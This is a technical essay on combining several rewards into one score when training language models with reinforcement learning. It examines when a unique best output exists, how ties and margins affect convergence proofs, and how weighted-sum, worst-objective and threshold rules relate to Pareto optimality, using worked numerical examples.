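# Combining several rewards into one score for language models, and the assumption of a single best output

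## Several rewards, one score, and what "a single best output" means

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a number for each attempt, and adjusts itself to get high numbers more often. Developers use it on language models that have already learned to produce fluent text. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. A newer variant uses verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. RLHF works on whole responses, whereas fine-tuning on examples works token by token (a token is a word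 or part of one).

One reward rarely covers everything people want from an answer. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Help me to lower my taxes". Advice on tax evasion would be helpful but harmful, while advice to move to a country with lower taxes would be harmless but useless to most people. So developers often give each answer separate rewards for correctness, brevity, clarity and harmlessness, combine these into one score, and train the model to raise it.

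Some proofs about this kind of training make the uniqueness assumption, which is that every prompt has exactly one output with the highest score. This assumption can fail because most good answers can be reworded slightly without getting any worse, and then two outputs tie for the highest score.

### From rewards to a score

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an output, meaning a complete response. A policy is the probability distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over outputs that a model defines for a prompt; multiplying the model's next-token probabilities along a response gives the probability of that response. If $s(x,y)$ is the score of an output, the expected score is the average over what the policy produces:

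$$V(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(x,y).$$

The policy gradient, $\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\,s(x,y)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\,]$, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the expected score fastest. Training estimates it from a batch of sampled outputs, and a step in that direction tends to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

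Many recipes add a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the model from which training starts. Lambert's reason for such restraint is that a reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so that optimisation easily goes too far. The usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of $\log\,[p(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With strength $\beta$, the quantity to maximise becomes

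$$V(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

With several objectives, each output has a reward vector, the list of its rewards. A scalarisation is any rule that turns this list into one number, the score. The usual rule is a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a weighted sum minus a KL penalty as the most natural extension of RLHF to several objectives. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same objective.

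For example, in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules set each reward to 0 or 1, and the weights started at about a third each. Three yes-or-no rewards allow only eight reward vectors. There are far more possible outputs than that, so many outputs must share a score, but this doesn't guarantee that more than one has the highest score.

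### Four outputs

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible outputs and that two rewards matter, helpfulness and brevity.

| Output | Helpfulness | Brevity | Score at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At equal weights, A, B and C have the same score, and all three belong to the best set, the set of outputs with the highest score for the prompt. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on brevity, A is the only best output.

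The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. In the second case it is 0.06 (0.66 against 0.60 for C). When outputs tie for the highest score, the margin is the gap between their score and that of the best remaining output, so at equal weights it is 0.20. If a prompt has finitely many possible outputs, as it does when output length is limited, a single best output always has a positive margin, but it can be tiny. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, A scores 0.606 and C scores 0.600, a margin of 0.006.

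So even a slight change of weights breaks the tie among A, B and C. But a paraphrase of A that is just as helpful and just as brief has the same reward vector, (0.9, 0.3), and ties with A at every choice of weights. A different scalarisation would not separate them either, because its only input is the reward vector. Separating them would require adding a reward on which they differ. Human judgements also contain ties. Yang and colleagues note that equal preferences between two responses are common in many settings, and that most earlier methods ignored such pairs.

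An output that scores close to the highest is often good enough. The near-optimal set contains every output whose score is within some tolerance $\delta$ of the highest. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains only A when the tolerance is 0.05, and both A and C when it is 0.10. For a whole policy, the corresponding measure is the value gap, which is the highest score minus the policy's expected score. A policy that produces each of the four outputs a quarter of the time has an expected score of 0.55 under both weightings, so its value gap is 0.05 at equal weights and 0.11 at weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

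*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a policy as near-optimal if its objective reaches a set fraction of the best attainable value, less a fixed allowance, regardless of which outputs it produces. One policy can therefore be near-optimal for many weightings, and the paper's method uses this to choose a small set of models to serve users with different preferences. In the example, always writing A is optimal at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and still optimal at equal weights. At 0.45 and 0.55, A scores 0.57, only 0.06 less than B's 0.63.

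An output is Pareto-optimal when no other output is at least as good on every separate reward and better on at least one. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, but D is not, because C scores higher on both rewards. When all weights are strictly positive, any output that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because an output that was at least as good on every reward and better on one would have a higher sum. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies this classical result to policies. The result can fail if a weight is zero. If brevity had zero weight, an output with rewards (0.9, 0.1) would tie with A, even though A scores higher on brevity.

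### One output, one policy, one reward vector

"There is a single optimum" can mean at least three things in this setting, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

It can mean one best output: the best set has one member. This is what the uniqueness assumption claims.

"A single best output" can mean one optimal policy, a single distribution over outputs that maximises the training objective. Without a KL penalty, and if the model can represent every distribution over outputs, there is one optimal policy exactly when there is one best output. This is because a policy reaches the maximum expected score only if it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. If two or more outputs tie for the highest score, there are infinitely many optimal policies, one for each way of dividing the probability among them. At equal weights, always writing A is optimal, and so is choosing among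 A, B and C at random. Both policies have the same expected score, so the expected score cannot reveal mode collapse, in which a policy concentrates on a few of many equally good outputs.

With a KL penalty, the two claims are no longer linked. If two different policies were both optimal under the penalised objective, a half-and-half mixture of them would have the average of their expected scores, but its KL penalty would be strictly less than the average of their KL penalties. The mixture would then beat both, which is impossible. So there is only one optimal policy, however many outputs tie (its formula comes later). That policy does not always write the best output. Suppose that the reference model produces A, B, C and D equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty for always writing A is then $0.1 \times \log 4$, about 0.139. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, this lowers the score for always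 writing A from 0.66 to 0.521. The unchanged reference model does better, scoring 0.55 with no penalty.

Even when only one policy is optimal, many parameter settings can produce it. For example, if a model stores a raw number for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities with softmax, adding the same constant to every raw number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The remaining meaning of "a single best output" is a single best reward vector. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the only best reward vector is (0.9, 0.3), but A and its paraphrase both earn it. A single best output implies a single best reward vector, but the reverse doesn't hold when two texts earn those same rewards. Different policies can also have the same average rewards. For example, a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has expected rewards of (0.6, 0.6), the same as a policy that always writes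 C. But a user of the first policy gets either a long helpful answer or a short unhelpful one, never a compromise between them.

Mukherjee and colleagues call the lack of a unique solution the main challenge in multi-objective optimisation. They mean that there are many Pareto-optimal policies until somebody chooses a trade-off among the objectives, which is a separate issue from ties between outputs. Fixing the weights settles which trade-off the training should aim for, but it can still leave A tied with its paraphrase.

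### Why proofs use a single target

A proof that training reaches the maximum score has to relate the size of the gradient to how far the current score is from that maximum. Both are easier to handle if there is a single best output, $y^*$.

With one target $y^*$, it is natural to fix the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest and show that the gradient has a sizeable component along it. Lu and Jiang do this in a convergence theorem that assumes a single best output with a margin. With two best outputs there are two such directions, which may align or partly cancel because the outputs of a neural network share parameters.

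Now take the distance. The value gap is a sum, over all the other outputs, of how often the policy produces each one times how far it falls short:

$$s(x,y^*) - V(x) = \sum_{y \neq y^*} p(y \mid x)\,\big[s(x,y^*) - s(x,y)\big].$$

Each shortfall is at least the margin $\Delta$ and at most $R$, the difference between the highest and the lowest score. Hence

$$\Delta\,\big(1 - p(y^* \mid x)\big) \;\le\; s(x,y^*) - V(x) \;\le\; R\,\big(1 - p(y^* \mid x)\big).$$

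Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the model produces each output a quarter of the time. The outputs other than A then have a total probability of 0.75, the margin is 0.06 and $R$ is 0.26. The bounds are 0.045 and 0.195, and the true gap of 0.11 lies between them. The value gap now approaches zero if and only if $p(y^* \mid x)$ approaches 1, so this single probability can be used to track progress.

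When outputs tie for best, the value gap can be zero even if no single output has probability one. At equal weights, a policy that picks A or B with probability one half each has a value gap of zero, so no policy scores higher, but it would look half finished if we tracked only the probability of A. For the value gap, we can fix this easily by tracking the total probability of all the best outputs. The policy that produces each output a quarter of the time puts 0.25 outside the best set, all of it on D. D scores 0.20 below the best, so the value gap is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Whether the argument about the gradient still holds after the same change depends on how the directions for the tied outputs combine.

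It therefore matters whether the guarantee for each theorem, training method, selection rule or kind of data depends on uniqueness, a margin, or only enough probability on good outputs. These conditions don't always hold together. Equal weights leave a comfortable margin below the best set but no unique best output, while weights of 0.51 and 0.49 make the best output unique by a margin so small that slight noise in the scores would hide it. A model might also have one clear best output that it produces once in a million attempts. A thousand samples will then almost certainly not contain it, and training on those samples gets no direct evidence that it exists.

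*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) keeps the conditions separate in a related problem, "sharpening", where a procedure should make a model concentrate on the responses to which it already gives the highest probability. The score is therefore the model's own probability. The paper defines a set of near-maximal responses, those with at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the highest probability, and a coverage coefficient, based on the average of one over the probability that the model gives to that set. The coefficient is large if the model rarely produces anything in the set. One of its theorems takes $\gamma = 1/2$ and models for which the set has a single member, so that every other response is less than half as probable as the best one. Even in this case, the theorem establishes a minimum number of samples that any successful sharpening procedure must collect.

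## Weighted sums, worst-objective rules and thresholds: when the best output is unique

Whether two outputs tie depends on their rewards and on the rule that combines them. Under a weighted sum, outputs with different reward vectors tie only at exceptional weights. Two other common rules are the worst-objective rule, which scores an output by its lowest reward, and the threshold rule, which maximises one reward among the outputs that reach a set minimum on the others. Under these two rules, a tie can persist while the weights or thresholds change, and an output can tie for best even though another output is better on one reward and worse on none.

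### How rarely a weighted sum ties

Suppose that two outputs have different reward vectors, $u$ and $v$. With weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ for $M$ rewards, they tie when

$$w_1(u_1-v_1)+\dots+w_M(u_M-v_M)=0.$$

This is a single linear equation in the weights. With two rewards, the weights are $w$ and $1-w$, and at most one value of $w$ solves it. With three rewards, the possible weights form a triangle, and any solutions lie on a line. In general, any solutions lie on a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the set of all weights. Finitely many outputs form finitely many pairs, so the weights that produce ties have zero total volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give a single best reward vector with probability one.

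Most of these ties are between outputs that don't have the highest score, so they don't affect whether the best output is unique. In the four-output example, A and D tie at 0.40 when the weight on helpfulness is 1/6, but B then scores 0.80. If a prompt has $K$ distinct reward vectors and two rewards, each vector's score is a straight line in $w$, so different vectors tie for best at no more than $K-1$ values of $w$.

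The result concerns reward vectors, so A still ties with any paraphrase that earns the same rewards. Developers also rarely draw their weights at random. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ParetoHqD* that several methods treat every objective as equally important. Equal weights are a single point in the set of weights, and they make two outputs tie whenever one scores higher on one reward by exactly as much as it scores lower on another.

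Yes-or-no rewards make such exact trade-offs common. With Lu and Jiang's three checks (accuracy, conciseness and clarity) and exactly equal weights, an accurate and concise but unclear answer scores 2/3, and so does an accurate and clear but too long one. These two answers tie for best if no output passes all three checks. If some output does, its reward vector is the only best one.

Random whole-number weights make it unlikely that different reward vectors tie for the highest total. This follows from the isolation lemma, which Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1987. If each of the $M$ weights is drawn independently and uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to $N$, then with probability at least $1-M/N$, only one of the available 0/1 reward vectors has the highest total. For three rewards and $N=100$, the probability is at least 97%, however many outputs there are.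 Dividing the weights by their sum afterwards doesn't change any ranking.

To prove this, fix every weight except $w_1$. Let $a$ be the highest total among vectors with a 0 on the first reward, and let $b$ be the highest total, not counting $w_1$, among vectors with a 1 there. Vectors from the two groups can tie for best only if $w_1 = a-b$. Since $a-b$ doesn't depend on $w_1$, a randomly drawn $w_1$ equals it with probability at most $1/N$. The same holds for each of the $M$ rewards, and two different vectors must differ on at least one of them, so the chance of a tie is at most $M/N$.

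### How small the margin can be

With whole-number weights and 0/1 rewards, every total is a whole number, so the best vector beats any vector with a lower total by at least 1. After the weights are scaled to add up to one, the gap is at least $1/(MN)$, which is 1/300 for three rewards and $N=100$. A larger $N$ makes ties rarer but also makes this guaranteed gap smaller.

Continuous rewards have no such floor. As a crude model, suppose that the scores of $n$ outputs are independent and uniform on an interval of length $2B$. They cut the interval into $n+1$ pieces, all with the same expected length, so the expected gap between the highest score and the next is

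$$\frac{2B}{n+1}.$$

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$ outputs of 100 tokens. The expected gap is then about $2B \times 10^{-470}$. For $B=1$, this is far below the smallest positive number that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, about $5 \times 10^{-324}$.

The model is very unrealistic. Similar texts get similar scores, paraphrases can tie exactly, and most strings of 100 random tokens are gibberish, so high scores should be much rarer than a uniform distribution implies. To isolate the last effect, suppose the chance that a score lies within $t$ of the top of the interval is $(t/2B)^k$ instead of $t/2B$. On average, the smallest shortfall from the top is then about $2B\,n^{-1/k}$ and the next smallest is larger by a factor of $1+1/k$, so the expected gap is about $2B\,n^{-1/k}/k$. For $k=100$ this is $2B \times 2 \times 10^{-7}$, over 460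 orders of magnitude larger than under the uniform distribution. So we can infer little about the gap from the number of possible outputs unless we know how the scores thin out near the top. Even the larger gap is probably well below the error of a learned reward model.

### When a tied output is worse than another

Suppose the example also includes an output E, with helpfulness 0.6 and brevity 0.8. E is as helpful as C, which has rewards (0.6, 0.6), but it is briefer, so C is no longer Pareto-optimal. C is still weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other output is better on every reward.

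Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, collects the classical results on which rules can return an output like C. Restated for outputs and rewards, they are:

| Rule | A best output is always | It is Pareto-optimal if | Can every Pareto-optimal output be best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | weakly Pareto-optimal | all weights are positive, or it is unique | guaranteed only for convex problems |
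| Worst-objective (Chebyshev) | weakly Pareto-optimal, for positive weights | it is unique | yes, for suitable weights |
| Threshold (ε-constraint) | weakly Pareto-optimal | it is unique | yes, for suitable thresholds |

*On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) proves by contradiction that a unique best output under a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. The same idea covers all three rules, because under each of them raising a reward never lowers an output's score. Suppose that a best output $y$ were not Pareto-optimal. Then some output $z$ would be at least as good on every reward and better on one. Its score would be at least as high, so $z$ would also be best, with a different reward vector. This is impossible if only one reward vector is best. The argument needs only a single best reward vector, so it still holds when several paraphrases with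 the same rewards tie for best.

The worst-objective rule can fail when its best output is not unique. C and E both have a lowest reward of 0.6, so the rule gives no reason to choose E over C.

Changing the weights doesn't always break a tie. The weighted form of the rule measures how far each reward falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and chooses the output whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 1 for both rewards, the shortfalls are (0.4, 0.4) for C and (0.4, 0.2) for E. With a weight $w$ of at least 0.5 on helpfulness, the largest weighted shortfall is $0.4w$ for both. They tie for first place for every $w$ from 0.5 to about 0.64, where A overtakes them. A weighted sum would rank E above C at every $w$ below 1.

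The threshold rule has the same problem. Suppose it maximises helpfulness and requires brevity of at least $b$. C and E tie when $0.3 < b \le 0.6$. The rule returns only E when $0.6 < b \le 0.8$ and only B when $0.8 < b \le 0.9$, and no output qualifies when $b > 0.9$. Miettinen warns that thresholds can rule out every solution, and that the method never finds a promising solution that narrowly misses a threshold. The chapter adds that uniqueness may not be easy to verify. For a language model with $10^{470}$ possible outputs, nobody can check it by enumeration.

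### Breaking the harmful ties

One repair is to find all outputs with the highest worst-objective score, then select the one among them with the largest sum of rewards. E has a sum of 1.4 and C has 1.2, so the procedure selects E. The result is always Pareto-optimal, but the procedure needs two optimisations. In training it would also need a tolerance, because a sampled estimate rarely identifies the exact set of best outputs.

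The augmented Chebyshev rule breaks the tie between C and E in one step by adding a small multiple $\rho$ of the sum to the lowest reward. With $\rho=0.01$, C scores 0.612 and E scores 0.614. E leads C by only $0.2\rho$, so a tiny $\rho$ leaves a tiny margin, but a larger $\rho$ can also reverse rankings between outputs whose lowest rewards differ. At $\rho=0.1$, an output with rewards (0.59, 1.0) would score 0.749 and beat E's 0.740, although its lowest reward is lower. Ties also remain possible. An output with rewards (0.8, 0.6) gets the same score as E at every $\rho$, but both are Pareto-optimal, so choosing either one still gives a Pareto-optimal output.

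Another option is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, such as $-\mu \log \sum_i e^{-r_i/\mu}$ for rewards $r_i$ and a small positive $\mu$. This score rises whenever any reward rises, so an output like C can never be best. With $\mu=0.1$, C scores about 0.531 and E about 0.587. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth Chebyshev rule to approximate non-convex fronts in a simulated city-planning task.

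Lexicographic order instead ranks the objectives by importance and picks the output with the highest reward on the first, using each later objective only to break ties. Miettinen reports that the result is Pareto-optimal but calls the method very rough, because the process will probably stop before it reaches the less important objectives. With helpfulness first, A wins with 0.9, and it would still win against an output with 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.9 for brevity. The method suits a yes-or-no first objective such as correctness, where many outputs pass and a second reward can break the tie.

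For continuous rewards, a developer can add slack by keeping every output within, say, 0.02 of the best helpfulness and then maximising brevity. The output with (0.89, 0.9) would now beat A. But this is a threshold rule with a threshold of 0.88, so a worse output can again tie with a better one, as (0.88, 0.9) would with (0.89, 0.9). Comparing the tied outputs on helpfulness breaks the tie.

### Outputs that no weights make best

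A weighted sum with positive weights always picks a Pareto-optimal output, but some Pareto-optimal outputs may not win under any weights. Without E, and with C moved from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.55), C is still Pareto-optimal, because A is less brief, B is less helpful and D is worse on both. But no weights make C best, because it scores 0.55 at every $w$, while A scores $0.3+0.6w$ and B scores $0.9-0.6w$. The scores of A and B average 0.6, so at least one of them is always 0.6 or more. The worst-objective rule chooses C, because its lowest reward is 0.55, compared with 0.3 for A and B. A threshold rule that requires brevity of at least 0.5 also chooses C.

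Gu and colleagues object to weighted sums partly for this reason, and partly because two samples with very different rewards can get the same score. They argue that training on a mixture of such samples can teach a model conflicting patterns. Instead, they draw a ray in reward space from the best value of each reward towards a compromise point that depends on the user's weights, and select training examples close to the ray. In the example with C back at (0.6, 0.6), equal weights give a ray from (0.9, 0.9) through (0.6, 0.6). C lies on the ray and A and B are equally far from it, so the method favours C but leaves A and B tied. D, at (0.4, 0.4), also lies on the ray, though C is better on both rewards. The method normally avoids samples like D by first keeping only Pareto-optimal data, but it adds samples from lower Pareto layers when too few are Pareto-optimal.

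Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Panacea*, that linear weights recover the whole Pareto front. Panacea is a single language model that takes the weights as an input and inserts them into small trainable matrices in every layer. Their theorem assumes that the model can reach the maximum score for every choice of weights and can represent every probability distribution over outputs.

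This is consistent with the theorem, which is about policies. The half-and-half mixture of A and B has expected rewards of (0.6, 0.6), which beats always writing the moved C. Mixing two policies mixes their expected rewards in the same proportions, so the attainable expected rewards form a convex set, with no hollows. Every point on the front of a convex set has a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. The hyperplane's direction gives nonnegative weights for which that point is optimal.

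A policy can be optimal for some weights without being the one that training with those weights finds. Without a KL penalty, the front over policies in this example is the straight segment from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.9). All its points tie at equal weights, and at any other weights only an endpoint is optimal. A model that always writes A for $w>0.5$ and always writes B otherwise reaches the maximum score at every $w$, yet it misses everything between the endpoints. *Panacea* assumes in the last step of its proof that missing a sizeable part of the front would lower the score over a sizeable set of weights, but here the points between the endpoints are optimal only at $w=0.5$. According to Miettinen's 1994 thesis, the same problem arises in linear problems, where the weights can in theory reach every Pareto-optimal solution but the usual solvers return only corner points in practice.

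Zhong and colleagues include a KL penalty in their RLHF objectives. This penalty removes the difficulty because it leaves one optimal policy for each choice of weights. The front then curves outwards instead of running straight.

Their treatment of the worst-objective rule also needs the penalty. It relies on a lemma that a solution is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is best under that rule for some weights. The classical theorem guarantees only weak Pareto optimality unless the solution is unique. If a prompt's only outputs were C at (0.6, 0.6) and E at (0.6, 0.8), every policy's lowest expected reward would be 0.6, so the inferior policy that always writes C would tie with all the others. With the penalty, each objective is strictly concave, meaning that a mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores. The minimum of several such objectives is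 also strictly concave, so there is a single optimal policy and the classical theorem guarantees that it is Pareto-optimal.

### Thresholds for language models

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds because users seldom state explicit weights and it is hard to know what a given set of weights would imply. Its method, MOPO, measures each objective by the probability that people prefer the policy's output to one from a comparison policy. It maximises this probability for a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, and requires the probabilities for the other objectives to stay above thresholds.

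These thresholds apply to averages over a policy's outputs, which can give a different result from a threshold on each output. A, B, D and the moved C show the difference if we use expected rewards instead of preference probabilities and ignore the penalty. If every output must have brevity of at least 0.5, the best choice is the moved C, with helpfulness 0.55. If only the average must reach 0.5, the best policy writes A two thirds of the time and B one third. Its average helpfulness is 0.7, but two thirds of its outputs have a brevity of only 0.3. That may be acceptable for brevity, but if the secondary objective were harmlessness, a policy could meet the threshold and still write some harmful outputs.

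To solve its problem, MOPO gives each threshold a multiplier that acts as a weight on that objective and rises when the policy falls below the threshold. In the example without a penalty, the multiplier settles at 1, where helpfulness plus brevity is 1.2 for both A and B. They must tie because a policy that mixes two outputs can be optimal only if neither scores higher. So although weights that produce a tie are rare, the threshold leads the method to one.

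With the KL penalty, MOPO's problem is strictly concave and has one solution, but that solution may not be Pareto-optimal on the preferences themselves. Suppose the only outputs are C at (0.6, 0.6) and E at (0.6, 0.8), the reference model writes them equally often, and average brevity must be at least 0.65. The two outputs are equally helpful, so only the penalty matters, and the best policy is the unchanged reference model, with an average brevity of 0.7. Always writing E would be just as helpful and briefer. A threshold of 0.8, the highest any policy could meet, would force the policy to do so. This fits the warning from Agnihotri and colleagues that the thresholds must be set properly for the solution to lie on the Pareto front.

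They motivate the method with a toy problem in which prompts $x$ and outputs $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. In one version the rewards are $e^x+\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-\sin x-y^2$. Policies trained on preferences from only one reward, on pairs where both rewards agreed, or on preferences from a weighted sum all missed large parts of the front. A rule that maximised the first reward subject to a threshold on the second came close to the front.

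The geometry of weighted sums doesn't explain the failure in this version. The first reward peaks at $y=1/4$ and the second falls as $y$ grows, so the Pareto-optimal outputs run from 0 to 1/4. Both rewards are concave in $y$, and each of these outputs is the unique best one for some choice of weights. The threshold rule, as defined, also used the rewards directly, whereas the policies were trained only on sampled preference labels. The comparison is therefore better evidence against those training methods than against weighted sums. Agnihotri and colleagues report that, on real preference data, MOPO achieved higher rewards with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and produced policies that Pareto-dominated the baselines.

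*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while the model is answering, without retraining it. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which means accepting options that are good enough. A pure satisficing rule would accept every output that meets all its thresholds, which would usually leave many tied. The paper's method, SITAlign, instead maximises a primary objective among the acceptable responses, and the paper derives bounds on how far the result can fall short of the best. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, SITAlign maximised helpfulness subject to a threshold on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat the leading multi-objective decoding method by 22.3% in win-tie rate for helpfulness. Win-tie rates count draws as well as wins, so this figure doesn't show how often SITAlign's responses were better.

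### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced results

Even when each choice of weights has one solution, it is hard to predict from the weights where that solution lies on the Pareto front. Miettinen notes that a small change in weights can cause a large change in the objectives, that very different weights can give similar solutions, and that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced solutions, even in convex problems.

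A KL penalty makes the switch from B to A more gradual, but it is still uneven. Suppose that A and B are the only outputs, the reference model writes them equally often, and $\beta=0.1$. By a formula given later, the optimal policy writes A with probability $1/(1+e^{-12(w-0.5)})$. When the weight $w$ on helpfulness is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, this probability is about 0.2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. Somebody who trained five models at these weights would get two that nearly always write B, two that nearly always write A, and one that writes each half the time.

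Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, correct for this by measuring distance along the front. For two objectives, they define the traversal speed $v(w)$ as the rate at which the solution's objective values move as $w$ changes. Adding up the speed from 0 to $w$ gives the length of front covered so far, and dividing by the total length gives a fraction $\Phi(w)$. To get $N+1$ evenly spaced solutions, they use the weights

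$$w_n=\Phi^{-1}(n/N), \qquad n=0,1,\dots,N.$$

In the example, which counts the penalty in both objectives, moving $w$ from 0 to 0.25 covers about 5% of the front, and moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 covers about 45%. Five evenly spaced solutions would need weights of roughly 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.

The calculation requires each weight to have a unique solution, because a weight with several solutions has no single position on the front. Jiang and colleagues guarantee this by assuming hidden strong convexity, which means that every objective becomes strongly convex after a one-to-one change of variables. Each choice of weights then has one solution, which is Pareto-optimal, and varying the weights produces the whole front. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty meets the condition if the policy visits every state often enough. Uniqueness applies to the policy, so individual outputs can still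 tie. The calculation also requires the two objectives to conflict at every weight, because otherwise changing the weight might not change the solution.

When $\Phi$ is unknown, as it is for a language model, SURF trains at the current weights, uses the measured results to re-estimate $\Phi$ and choose new weights, and repeats. Under further conditions, the error in the estimate shrinks quickly to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. In experiments on simple bandit problems, simulated control tasks and language models, SURF covered the front more evenly than the baselines.

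## Policy gradient over a fixed list of answers: what ties change

The simplest model of this training has one prompt, a fixed list of $K$ outputs, and an adjustable number $\theta(y)$, called a logit, for each output $y$. Softmax turns the logits into a policy, $p(y)=e^{\theta(y)}/\sum_z e^{\theta(z)}$. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. When outputs tie for best, policy gradient still reaches the highest expected score in this model, but it usually ends up putting nearly all the probability on one of the tied outputs.

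Each logit has a simple gradient:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(y)} = p(y)\,[s(y)-V].$$

So a logit rises if its output scores above the policy's average, in proportion to how often the policy already produces that output. The factor $p(y)$ explains why training can start very slowly and why the probabilities of tied outputs diverge.

### How fast the value gap closes

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study this model with scores between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. A vector is at least as long as any one of its components, so if there is a single best output $y^*$ with score $s^*$,

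$$\|\nabla V\| \;\ge\; p(y^*)\,(s^*-V).$$

They also show that a step of size 2/5 raises the expected score by at least a fifth of the squared gradient length. Together, these results bound the value gap by $5/(c^2t)$ after $t$ steps, where $c$ is the lowest probability that $y^*$ has had so far. If the policy starts out uniform, $c$ is at least $1/K$. The $1/t$ rate can't be improved, because the gap eventually stays above a constant times $1/t$.

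$c$ can be tiny when the policy starts from bad initial probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, three outputs have scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it moves towards the second output and needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. But the second output scores only 0.1 less than the best, so somebody who would accept a value gap slightly above 0.1 wouldn't need to wait that long.

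This suggests a bound that uses the whole near-optimal set. Write $N$ for this set at tolerance $\delta$, $n$ for its size, and $g=s^*-V$ for the value gap. Every output in $N$ beats the policy's average by at least $g-\delta$. If $g>\delta$, we can drop all the gradient components outside $N$ and get

$$\|\nabla V\| \;\ge\; (g-\delta)\sqrt{\sum_{y\in N}p(y)^2} \;\ge\; (g-\delta)\,\frac{p(N)}{\sqrt n}.$$

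The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that for a given total probability, the sum of squares is smallest when all $n$ outputs have equal shares. With $\delta=0$, the result is the inequality that Mei and colleagues give for several optimal outputs. They say that a little extra work removes the uniqueness assumption, but they write out the rest of their proof for a single best output.

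The rate carries over too. By the inequality, each step lowers $g-\delta$ by at least $\frac{p(N)^2}{5n}(g-\delta)^2$, and therefore

$$g_t \;\le\; \delta+\frac{5n}{c^2t},$$

where $c$ is now the lowest total probability that $N$ has had. It can't shrink to zero. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports an earlier theorem that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the highest value, and Mei and colleagues extend the argument to steps of 2/5. On a finite list, the probability of the best set must then approach 1, and softmax never makes it exactly zero on the way.

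A policy can therefore get close to the highest score without a unique best output or a large margin. In the four-output example with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, B and C score within 0.012 of A, and a uniform policy has a value gap of 0.056. Using only A, the best output, gives a lower bound of 0.014 on the length of the gradient. Using A, B and C with $\delta=0.012$ raises the bound to 0.019. The actual length is 0.043.

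The bound weakens as the set grows if the total probability stays the same. With half the probability on one output, the factor $p(N)/\sqrt n$ is 0.5, but with the same half spread evenly over 10,000 outputs, it is 0.005. Extra outputs can still help if they raise the total probability. If the policy starts uniform and $n$ outputs tie for best, their total probability never falls below $n/K$, and the guarantee becomes $5K^2/(nt)$, which is $n$ times better than for a single best output. The argument also works for any subset of $N$, so we can leave out members whose probability is too small to help.

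### Why proofs about sampled outputs exclude ties

Real training uses an estimate of the gradient rather than the exact one. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses an algorithm that samples one output, observes a noisy reward, and updates every logit. It proves that with a constant step size, the probability of the best output approaches 1 and the expected value gap falls at the rate $1/t$.

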